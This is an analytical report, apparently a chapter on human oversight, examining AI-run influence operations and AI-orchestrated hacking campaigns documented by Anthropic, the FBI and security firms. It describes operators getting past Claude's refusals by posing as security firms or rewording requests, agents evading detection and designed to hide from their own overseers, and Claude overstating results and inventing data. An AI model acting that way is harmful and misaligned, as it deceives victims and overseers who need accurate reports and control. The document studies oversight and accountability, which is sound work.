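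According to one undated NSA document, TURBINE would manage implants for attack as well as for spying, and the agency hoped to have potentially millions of them in all. Choosing a tool that disrupts a network other people depend on is a different kind of decision from the routine choice of a tool that copies a file. Probably the most important question about TURBINE is whether the Expert System's rules required a person's approval before an attack, and the NSA has not answered it.

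The reasons for leaving people out also differ. At an hour each, reviewing the 200 replies in the illustration would take one person about five weeks of full-time work a year, which a sponsor could easily afford. The obstacle is timing, because each review would have to take place during an attack. For TURBINE, the obstacle was a shortage of drivers, and the NSA could have hired more of them or kept fewer implants.

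## Fake-account networks: from stored scenarios to a model that picks the reply

Operators of persona accounts face the same shortage of labour as the NSA did with its implants. Every account needs a believable profile and something to post, and somebody has to decide which strangers it should answer. RT, the Russian state news organisation formerly called Russia Today, wanted to reach people outside its television broadcasts. By 2022 it had access to Meliorator, software that created and ran such accounts in bulk.

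The FBI made the Meliorator software public on 9 July 2024 in *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity*, an advisory written with a US military cyber unit and Dutch and Canadian agencies. Meliorator worked only on X, although its code also contained references to Facebook and Instagram. RT's affiliates used it to spread disinformation to and about at least seven countries, including Germany, Ukraine and the United States.

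### Souls and thoughts

Meliorator's control panel had one tab for "souls" and another for "thoughts". A soul was a false identity that became the basis for an account. A thought was a stored scenario, such as liking a post, sharing it, or commenting on it with a video or a link. The software could carry out a thought for one soul or for a whole group.

To create a soul, an operator chose an archetype and any other details that mattered to him. The software filled in the fields he left blank, which could include the invented person's name, location, politics and life story, so he could create many souls without making up the details of each.

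The archetype also fixed an account's role for as long as the account existed. Accounts with full profiles, including an AI-generated photograph, shared most of the content, while nearly blank accounts mainly liked what others had shared. The most convincing accounts used data gathered by a web crawler and repeated disinformation from elsewhere once they had some followers. According to the FBI, the archetype could also determine the topic and framing of an account's messages, so an operator could choose an opinion once and the software would apply it from then on.

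It is less clear who chose each action. The advisory describes the thoughts as automated, but it does not explain how the software matched a thought to a stranger's post, or whether an operator approved the match. In the autumn of 2023, an account posing as an American voter replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Vladimir Putin justifying the war in Ukraine. An operator could have picked that candidate by hand, or the software could have used a word list like the one in the harbour campaign.

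According to the advisory, Meliorator could also receive and answer direct messages but generally did not, because private conversations would have required replies in real time. A like suits almost any post that fits the account's politics, and a public comment may need no follow-up. But someone who writes privately to a supposed resident of Minneapolis may ask which part of town he lives in, and follow up with other questions. No stored scenario covers that, so a person would have to take over. By avoiding private conversations, Meliorator's users kept the network mostly to activity that people could prepare beforehand.

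### The editor and the FSB officer

The Justice Department published its account of who was behind the network on the same day, based on affidavits supporting its warrant requests. The affidavits do not name the Russians. "Individual A", RT's deputy editor-in-chief in early 2022, led the software's development, and "Individual B" and others carried it out while hiding their identities and location. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* adds that a senior RT employee had pitched the idea to his superiors, who agreed to it.

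In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, set up what the affidavits call a private intelligence organisation. The Kremlin approved and helped fund it. Its members included Individual A and other RT employees, and its real purpose, according to the Justice Department, was to advance the work of the FSB and the Russian government. The officer, Individual A and other members had access to the bot farm.

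The public record is unusually clear about who approved this covert operation and who built its tools, but less clear about who was behind individual posts. An account named Ricardo Abbott, of Minneapolis, posted a video in which Putin called parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania gifts from the Russian forces that had driven out the Nazis. Either a news editor or an intelligence officer could have ordered that post, and the published summary does not attribute it to either. Shared access made the system more useful to its sponsors, but it also let each of them blame someone else.

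Outsiders eventually stopped the network. CyberScoop reports that a federal court in Arizona issued two warrants on 27 June 2024, ordering a domain registrar to redirect two web domains to FBI-controlled servers. The network had used email addresses at those domains to register its accounts. Investigators also obtained a warrant to search 968 accounts on X. X had already suspended many of the network's accounts on its own, and it then suspended the remaining accounts identified in the court documents.

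The Justice Department said that the FSB's use of American domains broke US sanctions law and that the payments for them broke money-laundering law. It announced no charges or sanctions. RT did not immediately answer an email, according to a report in the Durango Herald. The account of the editor and the officer therefore comes from the investigators alone, and no defendant's lawyer has yet challenged it.

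### A model that decides when to comment

In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025), the American company Anthropic describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 persona accounts on X and Facebook for clients. The service used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post.

Meliorator also stored all of these actions except "ignore" as "thoughts". The possible actions had hardly changed, but a model now chose among them separately for each persona and post.

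According to The Hacker News (2025), which quotes Anthropic's full report on the case, the people running the service themselves maintained a structured record of each persona's characteristics, past interactions and themes to promote. The themes came from the clients' interests and included the United Arab Emirates as a good place to do business, energy security for European audiences, and the merits of certain Kenyan politicians. When the model chose to comment, it also wrote the comment in the persona's voice and native language.

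The model chose whom to reply to and wrote the reply, as in the least predictable version of the harbour campaign. The service's operators could predict that a persona would favour the client's side, but not which of the tens of thousands of real accounts it would reply to or what it would say.

The operators did plan for one situation, instructing each persona to answer with humour and sarcasm if somebody accused it of being a bot. That instruction is still a kind of script, but it fixes only the tone. Someone who correctly identified a bot therefore got a mocking reply that perhaps no human had read beforehand.

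A decision to ignore a post leaves no trace on the platform, unlike a comment, which is visible to anyone who finds it. An investigator who wants to know why a persona answered one critic and not another therefore needs the service's files or Anthropic's.

Claude had less independence in the 2025 service than this may suggest. People had built the system of records and accounts around it and delegated a long series of small decisions to it. Anthropic calls the arrangement semi-autonomous but gives no figures for how often the operators overruled the model. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of the company's tests on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps of a simulated campaign and could not effectively manage a network of personas by itself. Newer models may need less help.

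The results were modest. No content went viral, although Anthropic thinks the operators were more interested in long-term engagement. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of accounts, but that figure does not show how many people changed their minds. Anthropic banned the operator and found that the campaigns resembled state campaigns, but it could not confirm that any state was involved.

### Fifty posts at a time

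By September 2026, Anthropic had more cases to compare. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations. Four of these each divided the work between people and the model in a different way. Anthropic gives them labels beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group", and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on a single platform) to six.

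| Case | Who ran it | What people settled beforehand | Known human review | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-54004, Kenya | One person | Topics, arguments, hashtags, often draft posts | None described, but output came in batches ready to copy | 1 |
| GTG-54006, Bangladesh | One person | Format, tone and political side | Minimal | 3 |
| GTG-84002, linked to the UAE | One person, linked to government officials | A mission, in a doctrine file | One person managed all the work | 3 |
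| GTG-84006, aimed at Iranians | A group including at least four employees of an exile movement's media | A playbook, approved sources, banned words | A committee and several layers of editors | 2 |

The Kenyan operator left the fewest decisions to the model. They decided what the posts would argue before using Claude, and often supplied drafts that only needed to sound more natural. Claude then produced exactly 50 posts at a time, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition alliance was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands.

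In several sessions, the posts appeared in a panel with a button for copying all of them. A person therefore probably handled the posts before they were published, but copying 50 posts with one click hardly counts as reviewing each one. This may not have mattered much, because the posts were for a general audience. Nobody had to choose a recipient, and a clumsy sentence about electricity prices would have embarrassed the operator more than it harmed a reader.

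If it did hurt someone, the decision would be easy to trace to the operator, but the operator would be hard to identify. Anthropic doesn't know who the operator was or which organisation was responsible. It found no evidence of government involvement, though it considers the campaign plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. It discovered the case through a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, so a ban by one company evidently doesn't stop such people from running these campaigns.

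### An operator with time to check

The Bangladeshi operator left much more to the software. A custom program prompted Claude to write batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. Other steps turned these into audio and video, and a second program queued the videos for publication on YouTube a month or more ahead. The operation promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, to the party's rural supporters with limited literacy. It accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents, among other things. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this.

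The volume of work doesn't seem to explain the lack of oversight here, unlike in the harbour campaign, where reviewers were hurried. The operator generated at least 1,500 headlines but only about 300 full stories. At five minutes each, one person could have read all 300 in 25 hours. The publishing queue also left weeks to withdraw a video, far longer than anyone supervising MonsterMind would have had to intervene.

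The operator apparently saw no need to check, since the stories were meant to be false. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Reviewing a machine's choices protects other people only if the reviewer would reject some of them. This operator would have considered a story a mistake if villagers found it confusing or dull.

This operation was under meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, even though it ran with hardly any supervision. The software produced what its user wanted, and the user understood what it was for. The model may well have invented the details of an accusation against a particular student leader, but the user had ordered fabricated accusations in bulk and could not plausibly claim to be surprised by one of them.

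Stopping the operation from outside was harder. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects the people behind the operation to try again with new ones. Banning those accounts alone would not remove videos already queued at another company. Anthropic shared what it knew with the video platforms but could not identify all the channels involved.

### One mission, hundreds of sessions

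In the case that Anthropic links to the United Arab Emirates, a single operator ran an AI persona named "Deadshot" on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, a doctrine file gave the persona the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide.

A doctrine file is much looser than a script because it sets a goal and leaves the actions open. With the file in place, the operator did not have to restate the purpose each time, and perhaps did not have to think about it again. The file is also easy to change, so if the sponsors had made peace with the Brotherhood, the operator could have redirected every later session by rewriting it. The makers of Stuxnet had no comparable way to redirect the copies already inside Iran's controllers.

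The doctrine file did not remove people from the operation either, because much of the output was documents that had no effect until somebody used them. The operator produced profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament, dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and reports for a front organisation that had copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator also produced testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, written so that neither speech would mention the UAE. Those speakers could have refused to read it, a chance that the villagers watching fake news in Bangladesh did not have, but it is unclear how much the speakers knew about its origin.

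About 300 fake influencer accounts supported this work. An internal report called the network's "independence" its greatest strategic asset.

Anthropic says in its overview that the testimony was delivered at a live session of the council, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The more cautious statement is safer to rely on. The company attributes the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence. It says the doctrine file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, but this alone would show only whom the operator hoped to impress. Anthropic publishes little of the other evidence.

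NDTV's *Detected UAE-Linked Campaign To Influence Sudan Conflict Narratives* reports that the UAE did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked for comment. The UAE denies the broader accusation that it supports the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, but that denial does not address whether it ran the accounts.

### What a committee can approve

On paper, GTG-84006 had the most human supervision of the four. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The participants shared an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take a series of actions with tools towards a goal. They all followed the same playbook, and their workspaces had memory files containing approved sources, banned words and rules for running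 accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. Correctors passed material up to managers, and a committee had to approve it.

The agent also impersonated a real activist. An operator had it read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn how he wrote, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

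The committee could have approved much of this in advance. It could have considered whether to impersonate the man, which contacts to approach, and which subjects to avoid. It could also have read any text that was the same for everyone. For example, the impersonation accounts sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, and a committee member could have struck it out beforehand.

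The committee could not have approved an answer to something a contact had not yet said. Suppose a woman in Shiraz tells the man she believes is her friend that the police have arrested her brother, and asks whether she should still go to a protest on Friday. The playbook may contain a general rule against giving such advice, but the agent still has to recognise that the rule applies and then write a reply. If it encourages her to go, nobody on the committee will have approved that reply, even though the committee approved the playbook and the rule.

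Meliorator avoided this kind of exchange. Language models make it easy to continue a conversation, so the practical reason for avoiding one has largely gone, but the reason for having a person there remains.

One could object that a reviewer could have held each reply for ten minutes without making anyone suspicious, because people on Telegram don't expect an instant answer. The network analysed about 51,944 archived messages from these conversations. If the agent had written half of them and a reviewer had spent a minute on each of those, the checking would have taken about 433 hours, or 54 eight-hour days. A movement that runs television and radio stations could presumably find that time.

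A committee that meets beforehand can't approve replies in a live conversation, but one Persian speaker following the conversation could. Anthropic does not say whether anyone did this. Its phrase "AI-assisted" is consistent with a person reading the replies before they were sent.

Even a careful reviewer might have done little for the woman in Shiraz, though. A reviewer working for the movement would check whether a reply was convincing and kept to the movement's line. The network used the conversations to compile psychological and political profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and it sorted its targets by arrest history, among other things. Having a reviewer approve every sentence would not have changed what happened to the information she confided. The decision to pose as her friend did her the most harm, and the committee would have had plenty of time to discuss it.

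How far the movement's leadership was involved remains uncertain. Anthropic says that at least four of the people running the campaign worked for official NCRI media. It considers central direction likely, partly because of the committee, but could not verify how much central control there was. Its report contains no reply from the MEK or the NCRI. In Iran, the Young Journalists Club, a news outlet that calls the MEK a terrorist organisation, eagerly reported the findings. It recalled that Facebook had removed 128 accounts, 41 pages and 21 groups in April 2021 and linked them to the MEK in Albania. The outlet has reason to play up the story, but an earlier removal by a different company would make Anthropic's attribution somewhat more believable.

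### Refusals, records and bans

A language model falls somewhere between a copywriter, who can refuse to write an accusation, and a stored scenario, which cannot refuse anything. In a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to stories with anonymous sources instead. In a Malaysian election case, Claude refused several requests, including some after it had identified a document as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. These refusals may have spared particular people, but they did not end either operation.

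A copywriter who refuses to work on an operation may also tell somebody about it. When Claude does the writing, its developer can report the operation instead, because it has access to users' requests and Claude's responses. Such reporting is how the public knows what the doctrine file said and how the agent learned to imitate the activist. Outsiders had no similar record for Stuxnet, and they had one for TURBINE only because of a leak. A sponsor who runs a model on his own computers would leave no such record with an outside company.

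The record is also incomplete. Anthropic writes that its visibility ends once an operation goes live, so it relies on public sources and other companies for what happened afterwards. Its files can show what an operator asked Claude to do, but usually not who paid him or what his managers said in meetings. The company also chose which cases to publish, and describes them as notable rather than typical. It has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, and readers cannot check its account against the underlying conversations.

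Anthropic cannot hold anyone accountable, either. It banned the accounts in all four cases, as it had in 2025, and reported no charges or sanctions against the people behind them. The US government had more power over Meliorator's users and seized their domains, but the RT editor and the FSB officer seemed unlikely to face trial in Arizona. Neither the Justice Department nor Anthropic reports having notified the people the accounts deceived, so the activist's contacts in Iran may still believe they were talking to him.

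## Espionage run by AI agents with a handful of human approvals

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude to break into computer networks and steal data, with people approving only the main steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

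The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks, gave these to several instances of Claude and tracked the results. They hid their purpose from the model by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

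### What people approved

In a shorter post published with the report, Anthropic estimated that people made "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per hacking campaign. The post does not list them, but the full report describes four points at which people made decisions.

| Decision | What the person settled | What Claude had done since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Which organisation to attack | Nothing yet |
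| Moving from survey to attack | Whether to use a weakness that Claude had found | Surveyed the target's systems, tested the weakness and written up its findings |
| Using stolen passwords | Whether to go further into the network, especially into sensitive systems | Broken in, explored the network and collected the passwords |
| Taking and keeping data | How much to take, and what to keep | Searched databases, sorted their contents by intelligence value and written a summary |

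In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes what may be a fifth human approval. Claude sent the operator a list of the systems it had found and did not start testing them until the operator had reviewed the list.

The operators had few enough approvals to consider each one carefully. Six decisions for each of the 30 targets, at 20 minutes per decision (the longest review time in Anthropic's examples), would have taken one person 60 hours in total. The harbour campaign, by contrast, needed 111 hours of reviewing every day. The operators don't seem to have been rushing either, since Klein said they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

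Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was divided. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, breaking in and looking around, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

In the database example, Claude copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before anyone reviewed its work. The operator then approved the final selection of data to take. Anthropic does not specify whose computer received the download. If it belonged to the attackers, the operator was choosing what to keep from data that Claude had already stolen, and refusing approval would not have helped the people whose details were in it. The hidden account would also have stayed in place after a refusal unless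 somebody ordered Claude to remove it.

### When the summaries were wrong

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, argues that this slowed them down.

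An operator learns that a password is useless as soon as somebody tries it, but other errors can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose that Claude is inside a chemical manufacturer's network and describes a computer that monitors a storage tank as an unused test machine. The operator reads this summary and approves going further. If the intrusion then disables the tank's alarm, the plant's staff will probably find out before the operator does. Nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that this happened, but the report describes only errors that somebody noticed.

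Claude's judgement also affected what the operators read. If it rated a stolen document as worthless, they might never open it.

The model also kept the campaign's records, which tracked the systems it had found, the passwords and the stolen data so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams after the first intrusions. Those teams may not have chosen which networks to enter, and they would have relied on notes from a model that exaggerated. Anthropic mentions no record of who approved each step or why, so an inquiry by the group's superiors might have found detailed records of the software's actions but very little about why people allowed them.

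Claude's false claims gave the operators a practical reason to stay involved. But the operators were checking its work to protect their own operation, and they would have less reason to check a more reliable model.

Anthropic could also stop Claude's part in the campaign, but only once it recognised what was happening. Irregular points out that each request looked like ordinary security work and only the sequence of requests revealed an intrusion. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It did not name any of the operators.

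### Share of the work and share of the authority

The 80 to 90% figure measures the amount of work, and Anthropic based it on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It apparently leaves out the building of the framework, which Klein called "human intensive" and the hardest part of the system. It also gives no extra weight to important decisions, so a person's choice to attack a ministry may count for less than Claude's examination of one of the ministry's servers.

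Suppose Claude performs 995 of a campaign's 1,000 actions, and a human operator performs the other five, which include choosing the ministry to target and deciding to use its personnel files. Claude might well have reached the same files if it had tried a different server, but the ministry's employees would have kept their privacy if the operator had chosen another target. The operator made the decisions that mattered most to the victims while performing only 0.5% of the actions. Similarly, a judge decides a prison sentence even though the guards do far more of the work of carrying it out.

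By this reasoning, GTG-1002's operators bear most of the responsibility for whom they attacked and what happened to the data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition may also be fairly easy to meet here. Anyone who had spent weeks checking Claude's false claims knew its limits, and somebody knowingly aimed it at each target. The condition would be harder to meet if these were different people, like the engineer and the official in the harbour campaign. Klein describes an operator entering a target and clicking a button to start a framework that somebody had built earlier, which leaves it unclear whether they were.

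The opposite argument is that the operator may have seen too little to judge what he approved. Claude had searched, written up the findings and recommended the next step. The operator could accept or reject the recommendation, but he might know nothing about the options Claude had discarded. Five minutes is very little time to judge up to six hours of work. He may end up approving nearly everything, a risk researchers have tested in experiments on human supervisors. He also has the same problem as Anthropic, because a step that looks reasonable by itself may be part of something he would have refused.

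According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals who use AI to steal data for extortion very often do not understand the networks they are in and leave the specifics to the model.

This is a poor excuse for the theft of the ministry's files, because the operator chose the ministry and wanted the files. It is a better excuse for the disabled alarm at the chemical plant, which he did not want and had no warning of, but he would still have to explain why he approved an intrusion he understood so badly.

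Anthropic does not report how often the operators rejected Claude's recommendations. A rejection rate of one third would mean they were really deciding, but if they accepted every recommendation, the approvals after the choice of target may have been close to a formality.

### Doubts about the evidence

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed to the same gap after the report came out. She credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks standard tools could have done without AI. The framework relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, and an ordinary scanning program also performs thousands of actions without human approval. Some of the headline 80 to 90% may therefore be work that hackers automated years ago.

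Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help others recognise an intrusion. He also said the techniques were all off the shelf and defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with the company. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing to work with, but sharing indicators privately doesn't let the public check the account.

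The Stack reports a harsher accusation from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, one of Anthropic's competitors. He told US senator Chris Murphy that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their own favour. Wanting such rules would give Anthropic a motive to exaggerate, but it is not evidence that the company did. The shorter post did contain one exaggeration. Anthropic originally wrote that the model had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

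Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model and risk detection by that company when, she argued, it could have built its own system. She suggested that the attackers wanted Washington to know what they could do. If she is right, the publicity was part of the plan and the operation was hardly covert. Klein based the attribution on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and other evidence that he said he could not disclose. Neither he nor Saade can tell from the outside what the group's superiors wanted.

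Anthropic and its critics disagree less about how autonomous the attack was than the headlines suggest. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, but he also told CyberScoop that "you still need a human operator". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also writes that the attack was not entirely autonomous.

### From approving steps to editing instructions

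By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group it investigated, GTG-20006, spied on Ukrainian and other European governments, military organisations and drone makers. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. This fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group.

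GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage, from preparing deceptive emails to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. For the emails, Anthropic says the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions behind the automated workflows. It says Claude carried out parts of the intrusions "under the actor's direction", so people may have been more closely involved in that work.

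An operator who edits the software's instructions instead of approving its steps may never see a particular email before it goes out, but a sentence he changes can affect every email after it. In the harbour campaign, he would be doing the engineer's job rather than the reviewer's. He has to study what the software produces to improve it, so he probably understands its behaviour better than someone who approves summaries. This makes it easier to trace the results to him. But he has less chance to notice that a message is about to go to the wrong person.

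Another part of the system seems to have had no approval step. If a security product detected one of the group's programs, agents kept altering the program until the product no longer recognised it. People had decided in advance that this should happen, but defenders triggered each new version by blocking the previous one.

The operation also affected people whom nobody had individually chosen as targets. The group compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and sent connected guests' traffic and device details to its own servers. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, but other guests could have used the same networks. In North Africa, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority. Even if someone approved that theft as a whole, they could not have considered each person in the database.

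Anthropic found that people generally still set the targets and reviewed what the software took. Those were the first and last decisions in GTG-1002's campaign. Anthropic does not say whether people usually still approved the steps in between.

Software was also starting to influence the choice of targets. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates, ran a system that continuously surveyed organisations for weaknesses. People chose the first sectors, and the findings from each round added targets to the next. A survey is much less harmful than a theft, but it can determine which organisations a person later considers attacking. The system surveyed foreign governments as well as Chinese companies, but the operators did hands-on work only against victims inside China, so the foreign targets got the least direct human attention.

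### Eight agents in Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli cybersecurity company Dream published research on an intrusion in which people seemed to have even less to do. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Dream's account. Up to eight agents at a time attacked an Asian government over about four days. They compromised 85 government accounts, extracted more than 2,500 personnel records and moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream reconstructed the operation from an archive of 1,395 files that the system had produced.

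Dream did not name the government, but the technology news site Tom's Hardware reports that a person with knowledge of the incident told the *Financial Times* it was Taiwan's. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the next day that overseas hackers had used AI agents against Taiwanese government agencies in July.

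The ministry's confirmation makes the basic story credible, but its description gives people a larger role than Dream's does. Channel NewsAsia's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* quotes the ministry as describing a "hybrid approach" of manual operations and agent-assisted attacks. Dream says the agents changed tactics and checked their findings without human direction at each step. Both could be accurate if a person directed some steps and not others. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, pointed out that somebody still had to choose whom to attack and set an objective.

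Nobody has publicly established who the operator was. Dream thought the operator probably had a connection to China because the internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, but it did not attribute the attack to any country or group. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. The detailed figures come from Dream, which sells security services to governments and declined to share its data with Reuters.

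In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that there were no reports of general-purpose AI systems carrying out end-to-end cyberattacks in the real world. It listed as one obstacle that such systems could fail to recover from simple errors without human help. Dream's researchers call the Taiwan attack the first observed end-to-end autonomous attack on a government. They report that an agent looked for another method when one failed, and that separate agents rechecked findings before the system treated them as confirmed. GTG-1002's operators had to do much of that checking themselves.

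Letting agents do the checking reduces the human share of the work, but letting them choose targets would also take authority away from the operator. The attack on Taiwan spread from government systems to the government's suppliers and to energy companies. The operator may have listed those organisations beforehand, or approved each one when the agents reached it. If the agents went there only because the route looked promising, the software was also choosing the victims.

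## ECHOTRIBBLE: the US Army's plan for agents with minimal oversight

Dream could reconstruct the Taiwan attack because it had 1,395 files that the system had produced. The US Army is looking for agents that would leave almost nothing behind. On 19 October 2026, The Intercept revealed a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, run by Army Cyber Command, which leads the Army's defensive and offensive operations in computer networks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes documents circulated among possible contractors, which describe AI agents that would navigate an adversary's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets. Until now, soldiers at computers have done most of this work.

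ECHOTRIBBLE is still a plan, and no working tool is publicly known. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the command did not answer Biddle's questions, including how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.

Part of the plan is public. On 16 July 2026, SAM.gov, the US government's contracting site, published a call for companies to submit white papers on a tool that could move through infrastructure by itself and identify and neutralise threats or targets. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia, runs the project with the Army. According to the project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in networks cut off from the internet.

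Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, followed the competition through the centre's public records. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five companies presented their ideas in early October, and an assessment team picked one on 8 October. The centre has not named the winner. According to its June slides, the centre planned a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. If the winner needs six months from its selection, the prototype will not be ready before April 2027.

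### What people would decide

Operators could give the agents initial triggers that set what to attack and where. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* adds that these "predefined triggers" should help the agents tell targets from other machines. It also reports that the Army wants "Self-Directed Behavior", in which the agent would choose its own route to the target. In one example on the slides, the software starts on a single laptop, then looks for neighbouring devices and produces a version of itself to suit each one, whether a tablet, a Mac or a Windows machine.

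People can therefore write very little in advance. Stuxnet's makers specified the target equipment and everything the program would do to it. An ECHOTRIBBLE operator might know what she wants to disable but not which machines the agent will pass through to reach it.

She might not know what it will do on arrival either. According to a question-and-answer document for vendors, an agent could neutralise a target by disabling it, permanently or temporarily, or by "deleting the threat from the target". Deleting a hostile program from an infected computer may help the computer's owner, but permanently disabling the computer will not. The document describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions, so helping owners is probably a minor use.

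Suppose an enemy unit directs its drones from a server that also handles a town's ambulance calls. Disabling the server for an hour might stop an attack and delay a few ambulances, while disabling it permanently could leave the town without a dispatch system for weeks. An operator who sets only the target lets the software choose between these effects, and that choice matters more than the choice of target. She could make it herself by writing the permitted effect into the trigger, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the Army intends this.

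### The reasons for silence

The agents should report to the Army as little as possible, hide any transmissions they have to make, and delete themselves when they finish, ideally before the victim notices them.

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point give the best explanation for this in the Army's own research. Their paper, *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, is about such agents in general. They point out that military operators have to weigh a result against the risk that the victim works out who attacked, keep long campaigns secret, and judge when using a tool would expose it.

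These concerns are sensible because a defender who notices one message may find the agent and trace it to its sender. Defenders can also study a captured copy to build protection against it, or reuse it. Anyone can now find a reconstruction of Stuxnet's code on GitHub. In a network with no outside connection, the agent may have no way to report at all.

All of these are reasons to hide from the enemy, but the same measures also hide the agent from the people responsible for it.

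### What the supervisor loses

An operator on the loop can correct only the mistakes she can see. Suppose an agent reports every six hours, and it and each of its copies make another copy every hour. By the first report there would be 64 copies, including the original. With reports every twelve hours, there would be 4,096. If the original had misidentified its target, the operator would not learn of the mistake until thousands of copies had inherited it. Her order to stop would have to reach all of them, including any on isolated machines.

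Dotterrer and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They write that an agent loses its speed advantage if a person has to verify every action, but that "errors compound undetected" if checks are too rare. They would like agents to flag decisions they are unsure about, and they treat how often to check as an unsolved design problem. But an agent has to send a message to flag a decision, and the ECHOTRIBBLE agent is supposed to avoid sending messages.

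Self-deletion has one safety advantage, which is that a deleted agent cannot keep attacking after its sponsors lose interest. But it also removes the best record of what happened. If a clinic's computers fail on the day of a mission, investigators may have only the trigger, a few short reports and whatever the clinic logged. The Army might be unable to prove whether its agent was responsible.

That could be unfair to the operator too. The surviving record would include the trigger she set, with her name attached, but almost none of the agent's later choices. An inquiry relying on that record is likely to put too much of the blame on her, as in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

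### Controls that need no messages

Some controls can work without any contact between the agent and its operator, because people build them in before the launch.

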